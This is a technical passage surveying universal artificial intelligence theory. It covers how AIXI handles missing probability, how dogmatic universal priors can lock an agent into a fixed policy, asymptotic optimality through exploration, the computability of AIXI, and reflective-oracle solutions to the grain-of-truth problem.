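When negative rewards are possible, the worst continuation is worse than the interaction ending, and the Choquet value can be lower than the recursive one. The agent then has no reason to seek missing probability. Subtracting a constant from all rewards, including those in the imagined continuations, lowers the expectation under every compatible measure by the same amount, so it never changes the agent's choice. The reversal that Martin and colleagues found depends on giving the ending a fixed value of 0.

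The Choquet integral equals the expected utility on the termination reading if each finite history has the same utility as its worst infinite continuation. The termination reading is more flexible because it allows other utilities for finite histories, but the designer has to choose them, and some choices make the expected utility harder to approximate.

### Is pessimism justified?

Ignorance alone does not require an agent to expect the worst. Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for it to do so, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* concedes that its interpretation does not by itself justify the Choquet integral. A reader of Wyeth's post replies that an agent cannot optimize what it cannot predict, so the outcomes it cannot predict are likely to be about average, and therefore worse than those it can bring about deliberately. This argument supports some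 pessimism, but not assuming the worst case.

Wyeth also mentions a technical argument that the universal prior already contains something like Murphy. Suppose an algorithm can compute the lowest utility still possible after any history, and this utility does not depend on the actions. A short program can behave as expected up to some simple history, then always return the percept that leads towards the lowest utility. The universal prior gives this program substantial weight. But if the highest utility is also computable, an equally short program leads towards the best outcome, so the prior may instead resemble a rule that weighs the worst case against the best.

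### Normalization

One can also redistribute the missing probability in proportion to the predictions that remain. The normalized mixture has the conditional probabilities

ξ_norm(e|ha) = ξ(e|ha) / Σ ξ(e′|ha),

where the sum runs over all percepts e′. Each action has its own denominator. As with M, the denominator is never zero, because the mixture includes an environment that returns fair coin tosses.

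Normalizing the two-action environment in this way means that action 2 always gives a reward of 2, and always taking it has value 2. The four treatments compare as follows.

| Treatment | Value of a history that stops | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative value | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recursive value | The rewards so far | 1 | 2/3 |
| Choquet integral | The rewards so far plus the lowest possible later ones | 1 | 4/3 |
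| Normalization | Not needed, since no history stops | 1 | 2 |

Normalization hides a serious risk if action 2 really ends the history half of the time. But if half of the hypotheses merely make no prediction, the recursive value reflects a risk that does not exist. Wyeth favours normalization as a natural, if naive, response to unallocated probability, and cites its success in predicting selected bits, where unnormalized M can fail.

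Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that normalization never lowers the probability of a percept, so ξ_norm is at least as large as ξ everywhere. It therefore dominates every environment that ξ dominates, with the same constants. ξ_norm also does not assign probabilities to actions, so the bounds on percept errors still hold under arbitrary actions.

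However, ξ does not dominate ξ_norm. If the agent always takes the same action, ξ is a universal prior over percept sequences, so the earlier construction of strings to which M assigns a high probability of ending also applies to ξ. For each n, it gives a string with probability at least 1/n², up to a constant factor, whose two continuations each have probability at most 2^(−n). Normalization divides the string's probability between these continuations, so at least one of them receives at least half. For that continuation, the ratio of ξ_norm to ξ therefore grows at least as fast as 2^n/n².

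After normalization, ξ is no longer lower semicomputable. Suppose an algorithm could approximate ξ_norm from below. For a fixed action sequence, the probabilities of all percept sequences of a given length add up to 1, so lower bounds on all the others would give an upper bound on any one of them, and ξ_norm would be computable. A computable environment could then always return a percept to which ξ_norm gives a probability below 0.6. After t cycles, ξ_norm would give the percepts a probability below 0.6^t. This contradicts dominance, which requires that probability to stay above a positive constant. Leike and Hutter use the same argument for M_norm.

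Different ways of normalizing can also give different probabilities. Suppose two bits encode each percept. The first bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. After a 0, the second bit is 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise missing, while after a 1 it is always 0. The percepts 00 and 10 then have probabilities 1/4 and 1/2. Normalizing whole percepts gives 1/3 and 2/3, but normalizing bit by bit gives 1/2 and 1/2. Wyeth suggests a third option, normalizing each hypothesis that still makes predictions and then adjusting the weights.

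For sequences, one can instead remove every program whose output eventually stops. Leike and Hutter call the result the measure mixture, and multiplying it by a constant makes it a measure. This method does not carry over directly to environments, because whether a program stops can depend on later actions. Suppose a program prints its first percept and then hangs if the second action is 1. Removing it only for action sequences in which it hangs would make the probability of the first percept depend on the second action, which violates the chronological condition. Suwandi avoids the problem by mixing only computable chronological measures. As with sequences, however, no algorithm can identify the programs that compute them.

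## Whether dominance is enough for choosing actions

Any two universal machines can simulate each other with translation programs of fixed length, so their versions of M agree up to constant factors. If the translation takes 50 bits, for example, changing the machine adds about 35 to the bound on the total prediction error, however long the sequence is. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that theorists therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only results that hold for every choice.

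The same holds for ξ's predictions of percepts, but not for the rewards of an agent that acts on those predictions, because a wrong prediction can keep the agent from ever taking the action that would correct it.

### AIXI as a policy

Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let Γ_t be the sum of the reward weights γ_t from cycle t onwards, which must be finite. The recursive value function, divided by Γ_t to keep it between 0 and 1, gives a policy π in an environment ν the following value after a history h of t − 1 cycles:

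V_ν^π(h) = E[γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + … | h] / Γ_t,

where π chooses all later actions and ν returns the percepts.

AIXI is a policy that maximizes V_ξ^π(h) after every history h. In each cycle, it takes an action a with the highest value of

Σ ξ(e|ha) · (γ_t r + Γ_(t+1) · V_ξ^*(hae)) / Γ_t.

The sum runs over the percepts e, r is the reward in e, and V_ξ^* is the highest value that any policy can achieve from that point on. With finitely many actions and percepts, some policy always achieves this value, though several actions may tie. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends the definition from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function, which roughly means one that depends little on the distant future.

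The value of a policy under ξ is a weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

V_ξ^π(h) = Σ w_i(h) · V_(ν_i)^π(h).

As before, only percepts change the posterior weights w_i(h).

### On-policy and off-policy values

An agent that predicts with ξ learns the value of the policy it follows. If μ is the true environment and belongs to the mixture, Leike proves for every policy π that

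V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0

with probability one, on the histories that μ and π produce together. The convergence of the next few predictions would not be enough for this, because a value depends on the whole future. The proof starts by combining both environments with π. Dominance then implies that every event with positive probability under μ and π also has positive probability under ξ and π. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the two distributions over the entire future therefore approach each other, in the sense that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event tends to 0. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the two values cannot differ by more than that largest difference.

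The theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows. Suppose action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. In a rich environment, action 2 always gives 1, and in a poor environment it always gives 0. The prior weight is 0.05 for the rich environment and 0.95 for the poor one, and γ_t is 0.9^t. Trying action 2 once and then doing whatever turned out best is worth

0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.9 · 1/2 = 0.4775,

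which is less than the 1/2 from always taking action 1. The agent therefore takes action 1. Both environments predicted the resulting reward, so the weights stay the same, and the agent repeats the same calculation in every later cycle. It knows the exact value of its own policy. But its estimate for always taking action 2 stays at 0.05 forever, even if the environment is rich and the true value is 1.

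With a weight of 0.10 for the rich environment, the trial would be worth 0.505, so the agent would take action 2 in the first cycle and learn which environment it is in. Halving that weight raises the bound on the prediction error by only ln 2, or about 0.69, but in the rich environment the agent then receives only half as much reward in every cycle.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turn this weakness into a general construction. They start with any computable deterministic policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small number ε > 0. They then define an environment ν_π that gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ for as long as every action agrees with π. From the first action that differs, it returns a blank observation and reward 0 in every cycle, which they call hell. Since π is computable and ξ is lower semicomputable,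 ν_π is a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure. The dogmatic prior is

ξ′ = ½ · ν_π + (ε/2) · ξ.

By their theorem, if all actions in a history h agree with π and V_ξ^π(h) > ε, then the action π prescribes next is the only optimal action under ξ′.

The proof uses the fact that ν_π and ξ give the percepts in h the same probability, so their posterior weights are still 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), respectively. Continuing with π has the same value under both, V_ξ^π(h), which is more than ε. Any other action is worth 0 under ν_π and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

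With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% certain that any departure from π leads to hell. If π has an expected reward of 0.02 per cycle, that is enough to keep the agent from trying an action that would give it 1 in every cycle.

The theorem assumes nothing about the true environment, which affects the agent's behaviour only through the estimate V_ξ^π(h). By on-policy convergence, that estimate approaches the true value of π. The agent therefore follows π in the long run if this value stays clearly above ε. If the value falls to ε or below, the agent may deviate, since it then has little reward to lose.

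This exception disappears over any fixed number of cycles k. Only finitely many histories have that length, and V_ξ^π is positive on all of them, so one can choose ε below the smallest of these values. If k is large enough, the rewards after cycle k have almost no weight. So for every computable policy, some universal mixture has an optimal agent that achieves nearly the same value as that policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for each deterministic policy there is a universal mixture under which it is the only optimal policy.

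Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. (An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this, because it loses almost nothing by changing a guess that is almost certainly wrong.) Similarly, AIXI can get stuck playing one of many slot machines, as long as that machine sometimes pays.

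### The altered prior still dominates every environment

For every environment ν_i in the class, every sequence of percepts and every sequence of actions,

ξ′(e||a) ≥ (ε/2) · ξ(e||a) ≥ (ε/2) · w_i · ν_i(e||a).

The dogmatic prior ξ′ therefore dominates the whole class, with constants multiplied by ε/2. With ε = 0.01 this factor is 1/200, which raises the bound on the total error of percept predictions by ln 200, or about 5.3. ξ also dominates ξ′, because ξ′ is a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure. The two priors differ only in their constants as predictors of percepts under arbitrary actions.

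A single departure from π would usually expose the mistake. If the agent then received any percept other than the blank one with reward 0, ν_π would have probability zero, and ξ′ would make the same predictions as ξ from then on. Dominance guarantees that evidence can overcome any unfavourable constant, but the agent may never collect that evidence. It decides whether to do so by comparing values before the evidence arrives, and those values depend directly on the constants.

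Leike and Hutter also construct a universal prior under which an agent with a lifetime of m cycles has no preferences. Suppose actions are single bits. Their machine reads m extra bits at the start of every program, flips the kth action whenever the kth of these bits is 1, and runs the rest of the program on the altered actions. The extra bits are random, so the altered actions are fair coin tosses whatever the agent does. The first m percepts therefore have the same probabilities under every sequence of actions, and all policies have equal value. The construction multiplies the dominance constants by 2^(−m). Similarly, if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, Solomonoff's bound does not rule out an error at each of the first m bits.

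### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

These priors also affect the ways in which theorists had argued that AIXI is optimal. In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed to measure the intelligence of a policy by its average value over all environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ w_i · V_(ν_i)^π = V_ξ^π,

with all values taken before the first cycle. AIXI has the highest possible score, since maximizing V_ξ^π is its definition. But the score and the agent have to use the same prior. Leike and Hutter show that for any ξ and any δ > 0 there is another universal mixture whose AIXI scores within δ of the minimum under ξ. They choose a computable policy that scores almost as badly as possible and build the dogmatic prior for it. Such a policy exists because a lookup table can store the first k actions of an agent that minimizes reward, and later actions hardly matter.

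AIXI can also score badly if we keep its policy fixed and change the measure used to score it. Let ν be an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. Under the mixture (1 − δ) · ν + δ · ξ, AIXI scores at most δ, while any policy that takes a different first action scores at least 1 − δ. For every computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal mixture gives it a score within δ of the top score.

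Hutter also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion doesn't depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy satisfies it. Suppose a policy π were not Pareto optimal, so that some policy π̃ did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts of this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than π̃, which is a contradiction. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action.

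Hutter wrote in 2005 that AIXI could be expected to be universally optimal. Leike concludes that, until someone finds new arguments, AIXI is only a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of prior.

### Optimal on average

One reply is that AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

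A Bayes-optimal agent has the highest expected reward under its own prior, but this is also true of an agent that has the dogmatic prior and does nothing for fear of hell. Being optimal on average is therefore a reason to prefer an agent only if one already has a reason to accept the prior's weights.

Genewein and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice and that the average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems that have to work in ours. They suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Leike's analysis gives this some support, since a Bayesian agent can learn to act well from a history produced by a sufficiently exploratory policy, even if its own policy would not have explored. A record of someone departing from π and still receiving rewards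 would refute ν_π, but not a variant in which the punishment applies only to departures after the record ends. The weight of that variant still depends on the machine.

### Natural reference machines

The machines behind these bad priors look contrived, so requiring a natural machine might exclude them, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Müller (2010), who considered how likely universal machines are to simulate one another when the programs are random. A stationary distribution over machines would have given each machine an objective weight, but Müller proved that none exists.

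A simpler proposal is to accept only machines that have short translations to and from some standard machine. This leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it fails to exclude the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The opposite translation must describe the standard machine, π and ε. That description is short if π is simple, and doing nothing is one of the simplest policies. The proposal works better against the prior that makes all actions tie, because its translation takes m bits.

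Changing the universal machine can harm a computable approximation to AIXI even when translating programs between the two machines adds zero bits. Hutter's AIXItl runs only programs that come with a proof that they never overstate their own value. Leike defines a machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic while it runs each program, and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine behaves exactly like the original and defines the same prior. But the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that any program meets AIXItl's condition, and AIXItl therefore runs no programs.

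*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* concludes from such results that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it cannot be one that allows arbitrary weights. This rules out some candidates but doesn't identify a good one. Theorists also can't rely on results that hold for every machine, as they do in sequence prediction. For an agent with a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior, so no advice about actions holds under all universal priors.

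AIXI has another problem that a natural machine would not fix, because it arises under every prior. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI eventually acts almost optimally, on average over time, in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that Orseau disproved this in 2010 for all Bayesian agents with a fixed prior.

The proof uses an environment μ in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other, exploratory action leads to a long run of zeros. Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in μ. The runs of zeros get longer over time, so the true value of its policy at the start of such a run would tend to 0, and by on-policy convergence its estimate would too. But μ is deterministic and always predicts correctly, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. Since the safe action gives 1/2 in μ, the estimated value of the best policy is always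 at least w/2. AIXI must therefore stop exploring after some cycle. If another environment behaves like μ up to that cycle, but the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 from then on, AIXI never tries that action after the change and keeps receiving 1/2.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives an example with a small set of models and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent has to explore early on. But if it tries the uncertain action in cycle 100 and receives 0, further attempts are too unlikely to succeed to justify the reward it would give up.

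### Adding exploration

A policy π is asymptotically optimal if its shortfall V_μ^*(h) − V_μ^π(h) tends to 0 in every environment μ of the class. There are three main versions of this criterion. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to tend to 0 with probability one, weak asymptotic optimality requires its average over time to tend to 0 with probability one, and asymptotic optimality in mean requires its expected value to tend to 0. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter call the weak version the only known optimality criterion for general environments that is neither trivial nor subjective.

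*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that under reasonable discounting no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An agent must keep exploring because its environment may change at any time, and each exploration may reduce its reward. Leike stresses that this result applies only to deterministic policies, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal.

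Exploration also has to last long enough. The effective horizon is the number of cycles that hold all but a small fraction of the remaining reward weight. With γ_t = 0.9^t, the next 44 cycles hold 99% of that weight. A reward may come at the end of a sequence of actions that long, so trying single actions is not enough.

Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) adds such exploration to AIXI. In each cycle, it calculates how much information about the environment it could expect to gain. If the amount exceeds a threshold, which slowly falls to 0, it spends a whole effective horizon gathering information. Otherwise it takes one step of AIXI's policy. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal under every universal prior if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

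Thompson sampling explores without calculating the value of information. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, with no condition on how the horizon grows. If the agent draws an environment that overestimates the rewards, the lower rewards it receives are evidence against that environment. If an environment underestimates the rewards, following its best policy might never reveal the error, but the agent will sometimes draw another environment, such as the true one, whose best policy does reveal it.

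In the earlier example, the rich environment has weight 0.05, so the agent tries action 2 after one draw in twenty on average. The chance that it has not tried it after 100 draws is about 0.6%. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the original mixture. If the best policy for that draw departs from π, the agent tests whether departing from π leads to hell.

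This exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike considers a row of slot machines in which the first always pays 0.99 and one of 1,000 others always pays 1, while the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent that discounts future rewards at a typical rate stays with the first machine and loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 cycles. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 units.

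Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, use a similar remedy called optimism, in which an agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its experience still allows. They prove asymptotic optimality for any finite or compact class of environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes another remedy, an agent that predicts the future reward of each action without a model of the environment and sometimes acts at random. If its prior gives the truth positive weight, its shortfall eventually stays below a chosen ε.

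### Exploration and traps

Asymptotic optimality restores a guarantee that does not depend on the reference machine, but a weak one. It ignores what happens in any finite period and compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. As *AIXIjs* (2017) points out, once an agent has fallen into a trap with low rewards and no exit, no policy does better than any other, so the agent counts as optimal.

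An agent cannot learn to avoid some traps. Suppose in one environment, taking action 1 first leads to reward 1 forever and taking action 2 first leads to reward 0 forever, while in another environment the rewards are swapped. A deterministic agent loses the maximum possible reward in one of the two, and nothing it could observe beforehand would help.

An asymptotically optimal agent must test possible traps, because any of them might contain a large reward. In an environment class with traps, an agent therefore either falls into one or is not asymptotically optimal, a dilemma Leike credits to Toby Ord. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* concludes that the criterion dooms an agent wherever exploration is dangerous, and that AIXI may avoid this by deciding that the risk is not worth taking.

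Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI follows π. If ν_π is false, AIXI may miss almost all the reward it could have earned, and Thompson sampling would correct the error. If ν_π is true, following π is optimal, and Thompson sampling eventually sends the agent to hell. No history that agrees with π distinguishes the two cases, so an agent must either rely on its prior weights or deviate from π and risk hell.

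The conflict disappears when mistakes are reversible. Leike calls an environment recoverable if the future value lost by acting badly up to cycle t, and only then switching to the optimal policy, tends to 0 as t grows. In such environments, the reward that Thompson sampling loses per cycle compared with the best policy tends to 0 if the reward weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. With γ_t = 0.9^t, the horizon never grows, so recovery would have to become faster and faster. With weights such as e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon does grow, so the agent has more and more time to recover.

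A purely Bayesian agent can succeed if its prior contains only suitable environments, such as finite systems in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and every policy keeps returning to every state. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if the effective horizon grows without limit, because the agent then always has time to explore the whole system again. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent on a suboptimal policy. AIXI does not have Hutter's guarantee because the universal class also contains irreversible environments such as ν_π.

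## Whether the prior can be computed and whether its class contains the agent

The convergence guarantees for ξ assume that the true environment is lower semicomputable. AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI may lie outside ξ's class.

### Why the predictions are harder to compute than the prior

A prediction is a ratio of two values of ξ, so its estimate can rise or fall even though the estimates of the two values only rise. Suppose an algorithm's current estimates are 0.20 for a history and 0.16 for its continuation with percept 1, which makes the predicted probability of that percept 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. The algorithm then finds more programs that fit the history but continue with percept 0. The estimate for the history rises to 0.40, and the predicted probability falls to 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. Later it finds programs that continue with percept 1, which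 add 0.20 to both estimates, and the predicted probability rises to 0.36/0.60 = 0.6.

The estimates do converge, because the numerator and denominator converge and the denominator's limit is positive. But the algorithm cannot determine at any stage whether its current estimate is too high or too low. A function that an algorithm can approximate in this weaker sense is called limit computable. Leike and Hutter report that the conditional probabilities of M are limit computable, but that no algorithm can approximate them from below or from above.

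### The arithmetical hierarchy

Logicians rank yes-or-no questions by the searches needed to answer them. An algorithm can settle a question at the lowest level, Δ1, in finite time. A Σ1 question is whether some number has a property that an algorithm can check. One example is whether a program halts, since running the program will confirm a yes but may never confirm a no. For a Π1 question, a search will confirm a no but may never confirm a yes.

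At the next level, Σ2 questions have the form "does some number k satisfy P(k, m) for every number m?", where P is a property that a program can check. Π2 questions have the form "does every k satisfy P(k, m) for some m?" Whether a program prints infinitely many symbols is a Π2 question, because it does so if for every k there is a running time m after which it has printed at least k symbols. Each further alternation between "some" and "every" adds a level, and Δn contains the questions that are both Σn and Πn. The limit-computable functions are those at level Δ2. A program could compute them exactly if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any given program halts.

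A function f's level in the arithmetical hierarchy depends on how hard it is to determine whether f(x) exceeds a given fraction q. By this measure, the mixture ξ is at level Σ1 and its conditional probabilities are at Δ2. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable (Δ2), since a computer cannot even produce a converging series of guesses for anything above that level.

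### The levels of AIXI

The table below gives the upper bounds that Leike and Hutter proved for an agent with an infinite future. The iterative value function counts only rewards in histories that never end, while the recursive one also counts rewards received before a history ends.

| Quantity | Iterative value | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest achievable value | Π2 | Δ2 |
| An optimal policy | Δ4 | Δ3 |
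| A policy within ε of the highest value | Δ3 | Δ2 |

An optimal policy is harder to compute than the values because two actions may be equally good. Two values that agree to a million decimal places may still differ at the next one. Either action would do in a tie, but the agent has to establish that there is a tie. A policy that is allowed to fall short of optimal by ε avoids this problem, since estimating each value to within about ε/2 is enough to choose an action. The permitted shortfall can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses little in the long run.

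The recursive value is easier to compute than the iterative value because each further cycle adds a nonnegative amount to its numerator, which an algorithm can therefore approximate from below. The iterative value multiplies the total reward up to cycle m by the probability that the history lasts that long. As m grows, the reward rises but the probability may fall, so finding the limit over m requires a further search. With a fixed finite lifetime, that search is unnecessary, and the iterative value has the same bounds as the recursive one. The measure mixture, which removes every program that eventually stops, is above Δ2 for a similar reason.

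Much of the difficulty comes from AIXI's prior. If an agent knows its environment and that environment is a lower semicomputable measure, a near-optimal policy is computable.

Leike and Hutter also show that for some universal mixtures even a near-optimal agent has to solve the halting problem. They define an environment ν that gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ until the agent has observed n − 1 ones and then a zero. Action α then gives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. Action β gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if the nth program halts, and otherwise ends the history. An algorithm can approximate ν from below by running the nth program and adding the probability of the higher reward once the program halts.

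In the universal mixture ½ν + ⅛ξ, the environment ν still has four fifths of the weight when the agent reaches this choice. The better action is better by 1/2 under ν, and ξ can favour the other action by at most 1. The overall difference is therefore at least

4/5 · 1/2 − 1/5 · 1 = 1/5.

So an agent whose value is always within 1/9 of the best must take β exactly when the nth program halts. With the iterative value and an infinite future, a similar construction uses Π2 questions to show that, for some universal machines, even near-optimal agents are not in Δ2. For exactly optimal policies with the recursive value, the upper and lower bounds on computability do not match.

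### An environment that simulates the agent

These lower bounds depend on specially chosen mixtures, but AIXI is not computable under any universal mixture. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing an environment that runs a copy of the agent.

Suppose some computable policy π is optimal under ξ. Let μ be an environment that runs π on the history and returns reward 0 until the agent's action first differs from π's, then reward 1 in that cycle and every later one. (The environment behind the dogmatic prior does the opposite and punishes every departure.) Since π is computable, so is μ, and ξ gives it positive weight w.

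An agent that follows π in μ receives reward 0 forever, so by on-policy convergence the value that ξ assigns to π tends to 0. But μ predicts every percept correctly, so its posterior weight never falls below w. Departing from π would earn reward 1 in every later cycle under μ, so departing always has a value of at least w under ξ. If π were optimal, its own value under ξ would also have to stay at or above w, which contradicts the convergence to 0. Hence no computable policy is optimal under ξ.

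The proof does not rule out a computable policy whose value is within ε of the best, because w may be smaller than ε. It also shows that a deterministic AIXI is not lower semicomputable, because any lower semicomputable deterministic policy is computable.

### The grain-of-truth problem

When two AIXI agents play a game, each one's environment consists of the game and the other agent. If the percepts reveal the other agent's actions, this environment may not be lower semicomputable. If it isn't, it has no weight in ξ, so dominance doesn't guarantee that ξ predicts it well. The predictions may still be good, for example if the other agent happens to follow a simple pattern.

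Adding the missing agent to the class may not solve the problem, because it changes the first agent's mixture and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the second agent's class. Adding that policy changes the second agent's mixture in turn. Solving the problem requires a class that already contains the best policies for mixtures over its own members.

Finding a large class of this kind is called the grain-of-truth problem. The name comes from a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about infinitely repeated games. They proved that if each player gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies (a grain of truth) and plays optimally given those beliefs, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy.

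*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It considers a small class of policies that cooperate until a fixed cycle or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. Whatever an agent believes about which of these policies it faces, its best response is also in the class. If the class is extended with the policy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, the best response may fall outside the class.

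### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem for a large class by using a reflective oracle, a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program T prints 1 on input x with probability greater than a fraction p. The oracle has to follow two rules.

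- If T prints 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If T prints 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

This freedom avoids a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither rule applies.

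The oracle also fills in missing probability. If a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5. Between those values it may give either answer. Searching for the p at which the answers change from yes to no gives a completed probability of printing 1, between 0.3 and 0.5. The completed probabilities of 1 and 0 add up to 1, so every hypothesis becomes a measure.

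Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs a reflective oracle in the limit, whereas the original existence proof does not show how to find one. At stage k, the algorithm assigns provisional answer probabilities, in multiples of 2^(−k), to the first k questions. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the assignment already breaks a rule. If not, it refines the assignment at stage k + 1. If no refinement works, it goes back and tries a different earlier assignment. Each stage has only finitely many options, and the existence of a reflective oracle ensures that some path never fails, so the provisional answers converge.

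A reflective oracle is therefore much weaker than it may appear, and it cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about the program itself, without asking the oracle that question, and then reliably do the opposite.

### Agents and hypotheses at the same level

Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can generate, after the oracle has completed the environments' probabilities. The class includes every computable measure and a mixture that dominates every environment in the class. Including this mixture requires a solution to the problem with ratios.

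The program for the mixture approximates the numerator of each prediction from below. It computes the denominator to any accuracy by querying the oracle about its own completed predictions on the shorter history. The quotient can therefore also be approximated from below, so the program can generate the next percept with at least the required probability. The oracle then distributes any missing probability among the percepts. Since this never lowers the probability of a percept, the result dominates every environment in the class.

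The best policy is in reach of the same kind of program. With the oracle, an agent can compute the value of each action to any accuracy, because the cycles beyond a distant horizon can add only a small, known amount. Ties are no longer a problem either. For two actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β), Leike and colleagues define a program that prints 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2 and takes α if the answer is yes. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must answer yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may give any answer, but then both actions are optimal.

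Every lower semicomputable prior over the class therefore has an optimal policy that is computable with the oracle. Leike concludes that a Bayesian agent over this class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. If the oracle is limit computable, so is the optimal policy, whereas the bound for AIXI with the recursive value is Δ3.

An environment can now simulate the agent without defeating it. The agent's policy may be random because it depends on the oracle's answers, and a simulated copy of the agent gets its own independent answers. If the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, the copy's choice matches the agent's only half the time on average. Deterministic optimal policies still exist, but Leike and colleagues note that programs with access to the oracle typically cannot compute them.

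A grain of truth ensures good predictions along the actual history but not good actions. In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. Leike and colleagues give both players dogmatic priors and do not tell them which game they are playing. The first player then repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time. It could win every time by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern, but its prior leads it to expect disaster if it ever plays tails.

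Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this. In any computable game, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of its best response tends to 1, even if no agent knows the game at the start.

### Players who share an oracle

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) revise and extend the 2016 paper, which claimed that its class satisfies the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem but did not construct the required class of strategies. The new paper constructs this class and proves that, for any positive weights that an algorithm can approximate from below, it contains a strategy that dominates all the others.

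If every player in a known, infinitely repeated game uses this dominant strategy to predict the others and responds optimally, play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next reward end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, although no Bayesian player ever gains by randomizing.

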